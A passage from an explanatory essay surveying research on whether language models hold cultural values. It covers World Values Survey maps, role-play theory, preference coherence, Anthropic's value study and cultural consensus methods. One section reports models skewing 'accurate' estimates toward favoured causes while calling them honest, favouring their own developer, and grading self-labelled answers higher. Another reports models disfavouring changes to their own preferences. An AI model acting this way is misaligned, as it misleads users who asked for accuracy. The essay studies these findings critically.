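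The third assumption, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer as a given population would. Khan and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from those of the 15 countries, and divided this by the average distance between the countries. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model told to answer as a Nigerian was as far from real respondents as one country is from another on average. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with one that a program had optimised using examples of human answers. Both ratios are above 1, so answers from another of the 15 countries would, on average, have been a closer match than the models' answers.

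Newer models do much better on a related task. Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to estimate what share of a country's population would choose each survey answer, then placed the estimates on a version of the map. The average country on this map is 0.40 units from the centre, and the models' average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Part of the improvement may come from asking for a whole distribution, since a single answer can't show how a population divides.

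Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. Khan and colleagues also obtained a ranking of eleven countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so whether the model ranked the countries depended on the answer options. The model may still have a leaning, because "no preference" is also the reply that a developer would want from a polite assistant.

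### Steady answers and valid ones

Psychologists distinguish reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, which is whether they measure what they are supposed to. Nguyen and Ahmad state that their ratio tests only reliability. A program that answered 10 to every question would get a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was zero on six of the ten questions because it gave the same answer every time, yet it lies 3.05 units from GPT-4o, which comes from the same company.

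Outside evidence suggests that the map measures something real about human populations. A country's self-expression score correlates with indices of democracy at 0.83 to 0.90, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). A model has no parliament or elections to compare with its score, so the nearest equivalent would be how it behaves when it gives advice or writes a story. Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that survey answers predict that behavior.

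Another check is whether a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do. For example, people who want religion to have a stronger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey many times over, treated each conversation as one respondent, and computed the correlation between answers to every pair of questions. He then measured how far these correlations were from those among people in a given country.

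A model from the French company Mistral came closest to Americans' average answers. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, about the same as the difference between two Western countries. But the correlations between its answers were much less similar to the Americans'. Its table of correlations was 1.62 away from theirs, while the tables of any two human populations in the comparison were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. This may be because repeated runs of one model can't be expected to vary as different people do. If so, matching the average is also weak evidence that the model holds a population's values, because holding values includes connecting them to one another.

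Libovický also found that the results depend heavily on technical settings. When he made the same Mistral model choose the most probable token every time, its difference from the American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188, compared with a difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Tao and colleagues had used this setting for all their models.

Personality questionnaires have similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. A standard consistency statistic still looked acceptable. Models that stand in for survey respondents also tend to use a narrower part of the scale than people do, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) identifies as their most common failure.

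### A tilt without an address

The broad lean towards self-expression has held up through all of this. It appeared in Tao and colleagues' five models and in all ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, and it is too large for most of the noise to reverse. The biggest shift from a change of tone was Mistral-7B's, at 2.41 units. Even if that shift had been entirely towards survival values, it would have moved the model from 3.66 to 1.25, still on the self-expressive side. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Western-leaning default in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 recent models and also found most of them on the self-expressive side, according to a blog post by the investor Tunguz. The models were far apart, however, and the two furthest towards self-expression came from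 Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.

The tilt also affects how models describe other people. Of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested, all but Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash placed countries further towards self-expression than the survey does. The errors were small, averaging at most 0.118 units on a map where most countries lie within 0.7 units of the centre on each axis.

"Western" is a loose name for this tilt, because only the lean towards self-expression is consistent. Four of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models were on the traditional side of the other axis. The United States is strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, so a model that resembles Finland on the map doesn't have typically American values. The nearest country also depends on the question. When Daryani and colleagues asked about "a population of adults" without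 naming a country, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave answers closest to their own descriptions of Argentina. Gemini's answers were closest to its description of Uruguay, and those of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus were closest to its description of Taiwan. The map can't show which sources in the training data or later training produce the tilt.

Claims about exact positions have held up much less well. GPT-4o's reported distance of 0.20 units from Finland depends on the tone of the prompt, the wording of ten questions and the randomness setting. It also depends on the survey years used, because Tao and colleagues averaged each country's results over surveys from 2005 to 2022, and countries' positions change over time. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues followed over about two decades, only four changed little. The Institute for Futures Studies cautions that even the published maps are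 approximate, because people draw them by hand.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers show a region of uncertainty around each model's point and leave out questions with a ratio above 1. Showing the region would make the maps harder to read, but it would represent the uncertainty more accurately. The region around Mistral-7B would have to extend more than two units from its point to cover the shifts from tone alone. Leaving out the noisiest questions would remove those on abortion and national pride, which are among the best at distinguishing one country from another.

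## Does a model hold values or only perform them?

Even a perfectly reliable survey couldn't settle whether a model holds the values in its answers, because an actor who has learned the part of a monk can answer questions about God as steadily as a monk can. We usually say that someone holds a value, such as honesty, if they show it in many settings, act on it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and keep to it when a friend makes fun of it. Nobody meets these conditions perfectly. They concern behaviour, so a model could meet them whether or not it feels anything.

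Researchers often mean less than this by "values". *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts as a value any normative consideration that a model's response states or demonstrates, which would include the actor's lines. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) requires preferences that reflect general principles, but doesn't assume that a model follows those principles in every context.

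### A game with no secret object

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a part. Before the user's first message, the software gives the model a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, often with a sample conversation. The model continues this text as it would any other, and the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. The part can change during the conversation. Love triangles are common in fiction, so if a conversation starts to resemble one, the model may begin to play a rejected lover. This would explain why Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose that it loved him.

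They illustrate the idea with the game of Twenty Questions. A person who has thought of a violin has to answer every yes-or-no question with the violin in mind. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object usually hasn't chosen one. It makes each answer fit the earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. A player can check this by regenerating the last answer. The chatbot may name a violin the first time and a guitar the second, although they can't both have been the secret object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students.

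On this account, the model keeps open many characters that fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues call this set of possible characters a "superposition", a term from quantum physics. The characters may appear to have beliefs and preferences, but the model that generates them has none, so it would be a mistake to ask what the model itself values.

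The game shows that a chatbot may not have committed to anything it hasn't written down, but it is weaker evidence about values. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a hidden note would be enough to fix the object, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, where such a note could go. Regenerating an answer can also reveal stability. The secret object changes, but the capital of France stays the same, because the parameters make "Paris" the likely answer whichever helpful character is speaking. If an assistant gives the same advice about reading a partner's private messages in all of a hundred attempts, the choice among possible characters makes little difference to that advice. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about base models, and they warned that further training, which all commercial assistants have had, might blur the line between a model and its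 characters.

### Jazz, gospel and C++

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, apply the idea to culture. They write about perspectives instead of characters because a log file, or a program written by thousands of people, also has a typical way of expressing things. Training text contains the perspectives of many communities, and every prompt elicits some of them, so every answer depends on context.

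To test this, they gave a March 2023 version of ChatGPT questionnaires on ten personal values and on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Before each question they placed irrelevant text, such as a short chat about grammar or jokes, or the opening of Wikipedia's article on jazz or gospel. In another test they wrote the question itself as computer code. The chats and the code formats shifted all sixteen scores by more than chance would explain, and the music articles shifted thirteen. The model scored lower on benevolence, for example, when the question came as C++ code than in an ordinary chat. Many shifts were larger than those psychologists have recorded in people over eight years of early adulthood.

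We would hesitate to say that a person holds benevolence as a value if their benevolence fell whenever they looked at C++. The model that showed this effect is long out of date, but Khan and colleagues found that format also had large effects on later models.

Kovač and colleagues also measured how well models put on values deliberately. They named some values in the prompt and computed

control = mean score on the named values − mean score on the others,

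with all scores between 0 and 1. ChatGPT reached 0.68 on personal values, while older models such as OpenAI's Curie and Ada scored about zero. GPT models with reinforcement learning from human feedback did well, so the training that gives an assistant its usual persona may also make it better at playing others.

### Answering as someone from France

Cultural prompting asks for such a performance openly. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tried it on eight models with six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Each model answered Hofstede's 24 questions fifty times as "an average person" and fifty times as an average person from each country. The researchers then computed scores on the six dimensions and added up the gaps:

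distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|.

A distance of 120 means an average gap of 20 points per dimension, on scales that run roughly from 0 to 100. The table lists the sum of each model's distances to all six countries.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −24% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14% |
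| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | +38% |

Luther and Brown report different percentages for the models because they divide by the distance after prompting. Seven of the eight models moved closer overall, but even GPT-4, the closest after prompting, was an average of about 19 points away per dimension. The totals for all eight models also varied by country.

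| Country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,276 | 991 | −22% |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | −19% |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | −17% |
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | −13% |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | +4% |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | +14% |

All eight models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France, even when they answered as French people. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also found that models imitate national cultures poorly. Their answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every dimension.

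These distances are less precise than they look. The formula for individualism multiplies differences between average answers by 35, so a one-step change in the average answer to one question moves the score by 35 points. Llama 3.1 scored either 41.95 or 6.95, depending on the prompt, a difference of exactly one step. It apparently gave the same answers in all fifty repetitions, even though the researchers had set the temperature to its maximum.

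Playing a part isn't evidence against holding values, since a convinced pacifist can play Macbeth. Cultural prompting measures the range of parts a model can play, which was narrow for these models. Their failure to answer as French people would may hint at a default that the instruction didn't remove, or it may come from stereotypes of France in the training text.

### Choosing between two states of the world

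In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that models have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which state each model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of choosing A would cancel out.

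They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these numbers until they predicted the choices as well as possible:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the given number of standard deviations. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, the property right 0.4, and both a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more coherent the choices are.

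A utility function, which scores options by how strongly a model prefers them, fit the choices of larger models better. A model contradicts itself if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They also tended to give low rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. These rankings are still hypothetical choices, so they don't show that the models would resist pressure. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

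Khan and colleagues re-examined this study's ranking of lives by nationality. Adding a neutral option made such a difference because a forced choice offers no way to express indifference.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) further object that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed list, whereas real values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers a new library to a new stadium, it should also prefer a better library to the same stadium. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For each set and alternative, a model passed if it never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini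 54%, so coherence didn't simply grow with size. With reasoning turned on, these rates rose to 59% and 74%.

Even a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure in this test, but a model that chooses the same option regardless of the version passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80%, and also unusually flat curves. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. Cultures also differ a great deal on religion and personal freedom, so the models' choices were least orderly on some of the subjects where a cultural value would matter most.

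### Do the preferences affect anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate a model. They fitted preference rankings to seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise of funding. Work for an outcome the writer ranked high beat work for one it ranked low in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is close to chance. Work written after an explicit appeal to do well won 76.8%, so the models had room to improve.

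This doesn't show that the models have no values, because a conscientious translator also does equally good work for every client. The exception was when winning would fund something harmful, where the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that carried no such promise. A broad aversion to harm therefore affected their performance, although their finer rankings didn't.

Betley and colleagues found that the likely consequences of an answer influenced models even when users had not asked them to consider those consequences. In one test, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, but mentions a bet that will send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. When an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million in one example,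 and its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Comparing many such answers with answers to the reverse bet showed that most models leaned towards the good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 also gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias on that question.

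An influence that persists after a model is explicitly asked to be accurate is better evidence of a disposition than a questionnaire answer. But many of the effects were small, and in several tests the researchers inferred the value from the bias it was supposed to explain, so those tests aren't independent evidence that the model has the value. An exploratory test found that models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which fits poorly with Zhou and Ackerman's result. Whether a preference affects a model's work seems to depend on the task.

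### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's first study of the values Claude expresses in ordinary use, by Huang and colleagues, covered 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models and identified 3,307 values. Some, such as transparency, appeared across many contexts, while others were specific to certain kinds of request. The models usually supported users' prosocial values and resisted values such as moral nihilism.

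Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and from the 20 most common languages on its site. The researchers merged the earlier list into 339 values, and Claude labelled each one present or absent in every conversation. They looked for values that tend to occur together, much as the makers of the World Values Survey map did with survey answers, and found four axes. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a model wouldn't seem warm just because people told it sad stories.

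| Axis | How the models lean (in standard deviations from the average) | Languages at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Sonnet 4.6 to deference (0.14), Opus 4.7 to caution (0.24) | Arabic, English |
| Warmth or rigor | Sonnet 4.6 to warmth (0.17), Opus 4.6 to rigor (0.10) | Hindi and Arabic, English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Opus 4.7 to depth (0.23), Sonnet 4.6 to brevity (0.14) | English, Arabic |
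| Candor or execution | Opus 4.7 to candor, Opus 4.6 to execution | Dutch, Indonesian |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the axis from deference to caution. If scores are normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, so the difference is hard to notice in a single exchange. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values, a limit that The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also stresses.

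Anthropic is studying its own product and has an interest in finding good values in it. Claude also did the labelling, so its idea of warmth determined what counted as warm in Hindi. Such judgements may be biased. When Betley and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code grade answers that all came from one model, it gave higher marks to those labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. The July study compared only Claude models, so this bias couldn't have favoured Claude over a rival, but outsiders can't check the labels because the conversations are private. In Anthropic's favour, it reports the unflattering finding that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose". The profiles also match what users had noticed, such as Opus 4.7's habit of hedging.

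### Different manners for different company

Some variation is compatible with holding values, because people also adapt to whoever they are with. A doctor may break bad news gently to a patient and bluntly to a colleague. Economists have long known that people's choices depart from their stated preferences, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) recounts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models and 47 people declared in a questionnaire with those they expressed when deciding dilemmas, and found only a weak match in both groups.

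Demanding perfect consistency from a model would therefore be unfair. But a bystander could explain why the doctor changes tone, and the diagnosis stays the same. It is hard to think of a similar explanation for why a model would show less benevolence in C++.

Warmth in Hindi is a harder case. In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show Claude the same business plan and get different ideas of how good it is. If Claude is more encouraging in Hindi but still warns that the business will run out of money, only its manner has changed, whereas leaving out the warning would change the advice itself. Anthropic's study recorded which values appeared in the answers but didn't compare the answers' verdicts, so it can't show which of these happened.

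### Whose values are they?

If an assistant's caution and warmth are consistent enough to count as a value profile, the profile could belong to the model, the persona or the developer's specification. Anthropic's specification for Claude, which Anthropic calls a constitution, outlines core values but not how they should vary between languages, and Claude models differ in how they express them. A specification describes what a developer wants, but the model may behave differently.

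The profile doesn't belong to the model as a whole either, because the same parameters can produce a gruff sea captain when prompted. The best candidate is the persona that appears when nobody asks for another. Ajayi and colleagues cite research that links personas to stable patterns inside models, which affect many kinds of behaviour together, so this persona is more than a mask. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both answer as Claude, yet one is more encouraging and the other more critical, so the profile also depends on which model produces the persona.

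Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing a part and acting in earnest matters less once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account. If a chatbot deceives someone into losing money, the loss is real even if the chatbot was only playing a role. The disposition reading likewise depends only on how the assistant tends to act.

### Culture as a disposition

There is better evidence for such tendencies in models' manners than in their convictions. In everyday conversations, Claude encourages, warns and corrects people to different degrees in different languages, without being asked to. Models' choices about religion and personal freedom are much less orderly, and there is little evidence that these choices guide their behaviour.

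A tendency counts as part of a group's culture only if it also matches what that group treats as proper. Claude's warmth in Hindi may follow the conversational norms of Hindi speakers. It may also be a side effect of uneven training data, since Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more text. To find out, researchers would have to compare Claude's feedback in Hindi with the feedback Hindi speakers give one another.

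## Is what a model carries shared, as a culture is?

A culture belongs to a group, unlike a habit, which one person can have alone. Anthropologists have a statistical test for whether a group of people share a single set of answers, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. The test measures only agreement, but members of a culture also learn from one another and object when somebody gets things wrong. Experiments in which models exchange messages give some evidence about whether models do the same.

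### Finding the answers without an answer key

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presented what anthropologists now call cultural consensus theory, which addresses a common problem in fieldwork. Suppose an anthropologist asks people in a town which diseases are contagious, and they disagree. Some know the local beliefs better than others, but the anthropologist has no answer key to mark their answers against.

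The solution relies on the fact that people who know a subject tend to agree about it. Tennis players mostly give the same answers to questions about tennis, while people who have never played guess, and their guesses vary. Agreement can therefore measure knowledge if three assumptions hold: one set of correct answers applies to everyone in the sample, each person answers independently, and the questions are about equally difficult. "Correct" means correct by the group's own standards, so a town's shared beliefs about illness can count as correct even if they are medically wrong.

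Romney and colleagues call the probability that a person knows an answer that person's cultural competence, *D*. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses among the *L* options. Two people then give the same answer with probability

P(match) = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / *L*.

Rearranging the formula removes the matches that come from guessing:

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*L* × P(match) − 1) / (*L* − 1).

If two people match on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, the product of their competences is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. One pair isn't enough to tell who knows more, since 0.6 could be 1 × 0.6 or about 0.77 × 0.77. But three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out three competences, and larger groups have more pairs than people. The method then combines the answers, giving more weight to those of more competent people. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers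 "false", the probability that "true" is correct is about 86%.

To test the method on questions with known answers, the researchers gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Estimates of competence based only on how much the students agreed with one another correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from their scores. The method recovered the right answer to every question but one, where most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, it still got 37 of the 40 right.

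### One culture or two?

The method gives meaningless results if the respondents belong to two groups with different answers, so researchers check for this first. They put the corrected agreement of every pair of respondents into a table, the agreement matrix, and compute its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement follows one pattern across the respondents. If everyone draws on the same answers, the first eigenvalue is large and the rest are small. Romney and colleagues wanted the first eigenvalue to be several times the second, and every respondent to be positively related to the first pattern. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger, 1999) gives the usual threshold as a ratio of three.

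For example, with four respondents, the simplest version of the matrix has a 1 wherever a respondent is compared with themselves, so the four eigenvalues always add up to 4. If every pair agrees at 0.6, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 and each of the others is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the respondents instead form two pairs that agree at 0.8 internally and have no agreement between them, two eigenvalues are 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the other two are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

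| Four respondents | Corrected agreement | Eigenvalues | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.6 for every pair | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 7 |
| Two groups | 0.8 within each group, 0 between them | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| Four identical copies | 1 for every pair | 4, 0, 0, 0 | No upper limit |

The copies get the best possible result even though none has learned anything from another. They violate the assumption of independence, because giving a questionnaire to four copies of a program is like photocopying one completed form three times. Pothugunta and Lalor point out that identical answers also make it impossible to measure differences in competence.

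Real data can clearly fail the test. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones. The first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in their agreement and the second for 8%, a ratio of about nine. The researchers also asked whether each disease needed a "hot" or a "cold" medicine, a distinction in traditional medicine. For that question, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 respondents were negatively related to the first pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

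### Agreement without learning

Aunger drew a different conclusion from such results. Ideas about hot and cold go back to the bodily "humours" of Hippocrates, and few people would invent them on their own, so almost everyone who holds them must have learned them from somebody else. By most definitions this makes them cultural, even though studies keep finding too little agreement to pass the test. Americans have no such system, yet one study found that they classified foods as hot or cold as consistently as people who do. They apparently relied on how spicy a food is and how warm people serve it. Passing or failing the test therefore doesn't establish whether a group shares a tradition.

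Aunger also tried the method on the food avoidances of 450 people in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. The beliefs that counted as the consensus depended on whom he included. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group gave results that differed almost as much as those from different ethnic groups. He admitted that some of the ways he divided the data broke the unwritten rules of the method, and his referees objected to them. This part of his case is therefore weaker than the examples of hot and cold foods.

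Aunger proposed that a belief is cultural if people learn it from others, however few of them hold it. D'Andrade had emphasised "the use of it, not how it is learned", and counted knowledge as cultural if other people in the group penalise those who lack it or misuse it. Suppose two sisters avoid a certain fruit because their grandmother did. Aunger would already call this culture, while D'Andrade would do so once relatives scold a cousin for eating the fruit. A culture in the full sense is both learned from others and enforced by the group, and the agreement matrix doesn't measure either feature.

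Agreement does show that the respondents' answers have a shared source. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) quotes an earlier explanation of why such methods work, that people who give similar answers to 40 questions must be drawing on "a common underlying information source". In a small town, much of that information comes from other people in the town. For language models, it could come from overlapping training text, similar post-training or the same parameters.

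### Ten models answer for ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to sixty sets of answers for each country, generated by their ten models. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five have more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). The questions came from twelve subject areas of the World Values Survey.

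For each country and subject, they worked out one consensus among the people surveyed and another among the models. They then made two comparisons. The first is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers are the same after rounding. The second is the difference in how strong the consensus is, where

strength = first eigenvalue / sum of all eigenvalues.

In the examples with four respondents, the strength is 70% for the single group and 45% for the two pairs. A positive difference means the models agree with each other more than the people do.

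| Subject | Same answer, less diverse countries (%) | Same answer, more diverse countries (%) | Models' strength minus people's, less diverse countries (points) | Models' strength minus people's, more diverse countries (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88 | 80 | +12.1 | +22.8 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36 | 44 | −30.5 | −3.1 |
| Science and technology | 48 | 36 | +15.0 | +20.2 |

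Pothugunta and Lalor describe a different pattern in each subject. On corruption, the models gave the same answers as people but agreed on them too strongly, which they call "consensus inflation". On happiness, the models agreed less than people did, and mostly on different answers, which they call a "consensus gap". On science, the models agreed more than people did, but usually on answers that people did not give, which they call a "heterogeneity gap".

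Each percentage rests on five questions in five countries, so 88% means 22 matches out of 25. Part of the contrast between corruption and science may come from their different scales. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten, and a model consensus of 6 counts as a complete miss if the human consensus is 7. The happiness questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or has felt unsafe from crime at home. In Germany or Japan, most people can say "never" because they are fairly well off, so the strong human consensus that the models missed probably reflects similar circumstances rather than a learned, shared belief.

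The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the inflation, since most of them ask how someone from the country would answer. If sixty good pollsters were asked how someone from Greece would rate corruption in the police, they would agree with one another more than Greeks do, because each would name the most typical answer. Naming the typical answer would also raise competence scores, which here measure closeness to the majority's answers. Pothugunta and Lalor analysed people and models together and found that models scored higher than the average person in some subjects. They warn that this doesn't mean the models know the culture better.

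The sixty sets of answers also come from far fewer than sixty independent sources. Five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, two are Llama models from Meta, and two come from OpenAI. Still, models from different companies converged on answers about science that don't match people's. This suggests that they have a common picture of national opinion, but they could have got it from the same web pages without any contact with one another.

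### Four personas from one model

A second study from 2026 comes close to the case of the four identical copies. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wanted to bring a model's moral choices closer to those of a given country without retraining the model. Their method puts each question to one model four times, under the personas of a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older person and an average citizen. Each persona is described in a paragraph based on the country's World Values Survey results. For each of 20 countries, the questions are 310 dilemmas about car crashes, such as whether to spare a younger person or an older one.

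The researchers then treated the four personas as informants and computed the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second to check that the panel had not split into four unrelated caricatures.

| Model | Median ratio | Countries with a ratio above 3 | Dilemmas on which the four disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 20 of 20 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.2 | 20 of 20 | 10.9 |

These ratios are more than twice the Guatemalans' ratio on contagion, which was the clearest cultural pattern Romney and colleagues found. But some of the agreement comes from the prompts. The descriptions of the four American personas match on eight of ten points, including religion, trust and child-rearing, and differ only in national pride and in how strictly the personas judge contested moral acts.

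More of what the personas share comes from the model than from the survey profile they are given. Dao-Sy and colleagues gave each country's panel of four personas the profile of another country chosen at random. If the personas' choices depended closely on the profile, the swap should have moved them much further from the real population's choices. The average distance rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 with the smaller model and from 0.395 to 0.412 with the larger. The correct profile gave better results in only 11 of the 20 countries with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. Little of what the four personas had in common was therefore specific to their assigned country.

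The test showed that the panel gave coherent answers, which was what Dao-Sy and colleagues needed. It can't show that the panel shares a culture, because a single model answering as four similar people will pass for the same reason as one person filling in four forms.

### Settling on a name

Models could also come to agree by interacting with one another, as people often do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Two agents, each run by a language model, pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent then plays with another partner, and its prompt lists both players' choices and the points from its own recent rounds. No agent sees the whole group or is told to make everyone agree, but the groups settle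 on a single name.

The agents learn from others by changing what they do in response to what their partners did, which did not happen in the survey study or the persona panels. The result is a convention only if it could have turned out differently, as with driving on the left or the right. The researchers ran the game 40 times with each of several pairs of names.

| Names to choose from | More frequent outcome | Runs with that outcome |
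|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

With the first three pairs, the groups never settled on the other name. When the researchers offered all 26 letters, single agents already preferred "A" before they had played a round, and the groups settled on "A" too. Such outcomes owe more to preferences the agents started with than to anything they worked out together. Only the results for F and J look consistent with an even chance, which would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 more than a quarter of the time. That pair is therefore the best example of a convention in the table.

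Ashery and colleagues also report that a group can favour one name even when its members individually show no preference. The preference must then come from how agents react to a run of matches and mismatches, and agents running on the same model react the same way. Human groups also share habits of mind, but their members differ more than copies of one model do.

In a further test, a minority of agents that always used a different name could get the whole group to adopt it. The agents evidently followed what their partners did, as they would with a convention. But the convention is thin, because agents lost points for a mismatch only under a rule the experimenters had set, and no agent could tell another that it had used the wrong name. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a collision but also faces horns and fines, which have no equivalent in the naming game.

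### What survives retelling

Unlike a convention, which can last for a single game, a tradition has to pass from one person to the next. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied this with a method also used in research on human cultural evolution. In a chain of models, each model receives a text, writes its own version, and passes only that version to the next. They measured how properties such as length and toxicity changed along the chain.

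A small bias in one retelling can become a large change over many. Suppose a text starts with a toxicity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each retelling moves it 30% of the way to 0.1. The toxicity is 0.59 after one step, about 0.22 after five, and about 0.12 after ten. A text that starts at 0.3 will also end up near 0.1. An attractor is a value that chains of retellings drift towards from different starting points. Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors for toxicity than for length, so differences in toxicity between the original texts disappeared more thoroughly than differences in length.

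Human retelling has attractors too. According to Sperber, whom Aunger cites, the beliefs that spread widely are easy to communicate and change little as people pass them on. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932, English participants who retold a Native American story mistakenly replaced some of its details with ones from their own culture, such as turning canoes into boats.

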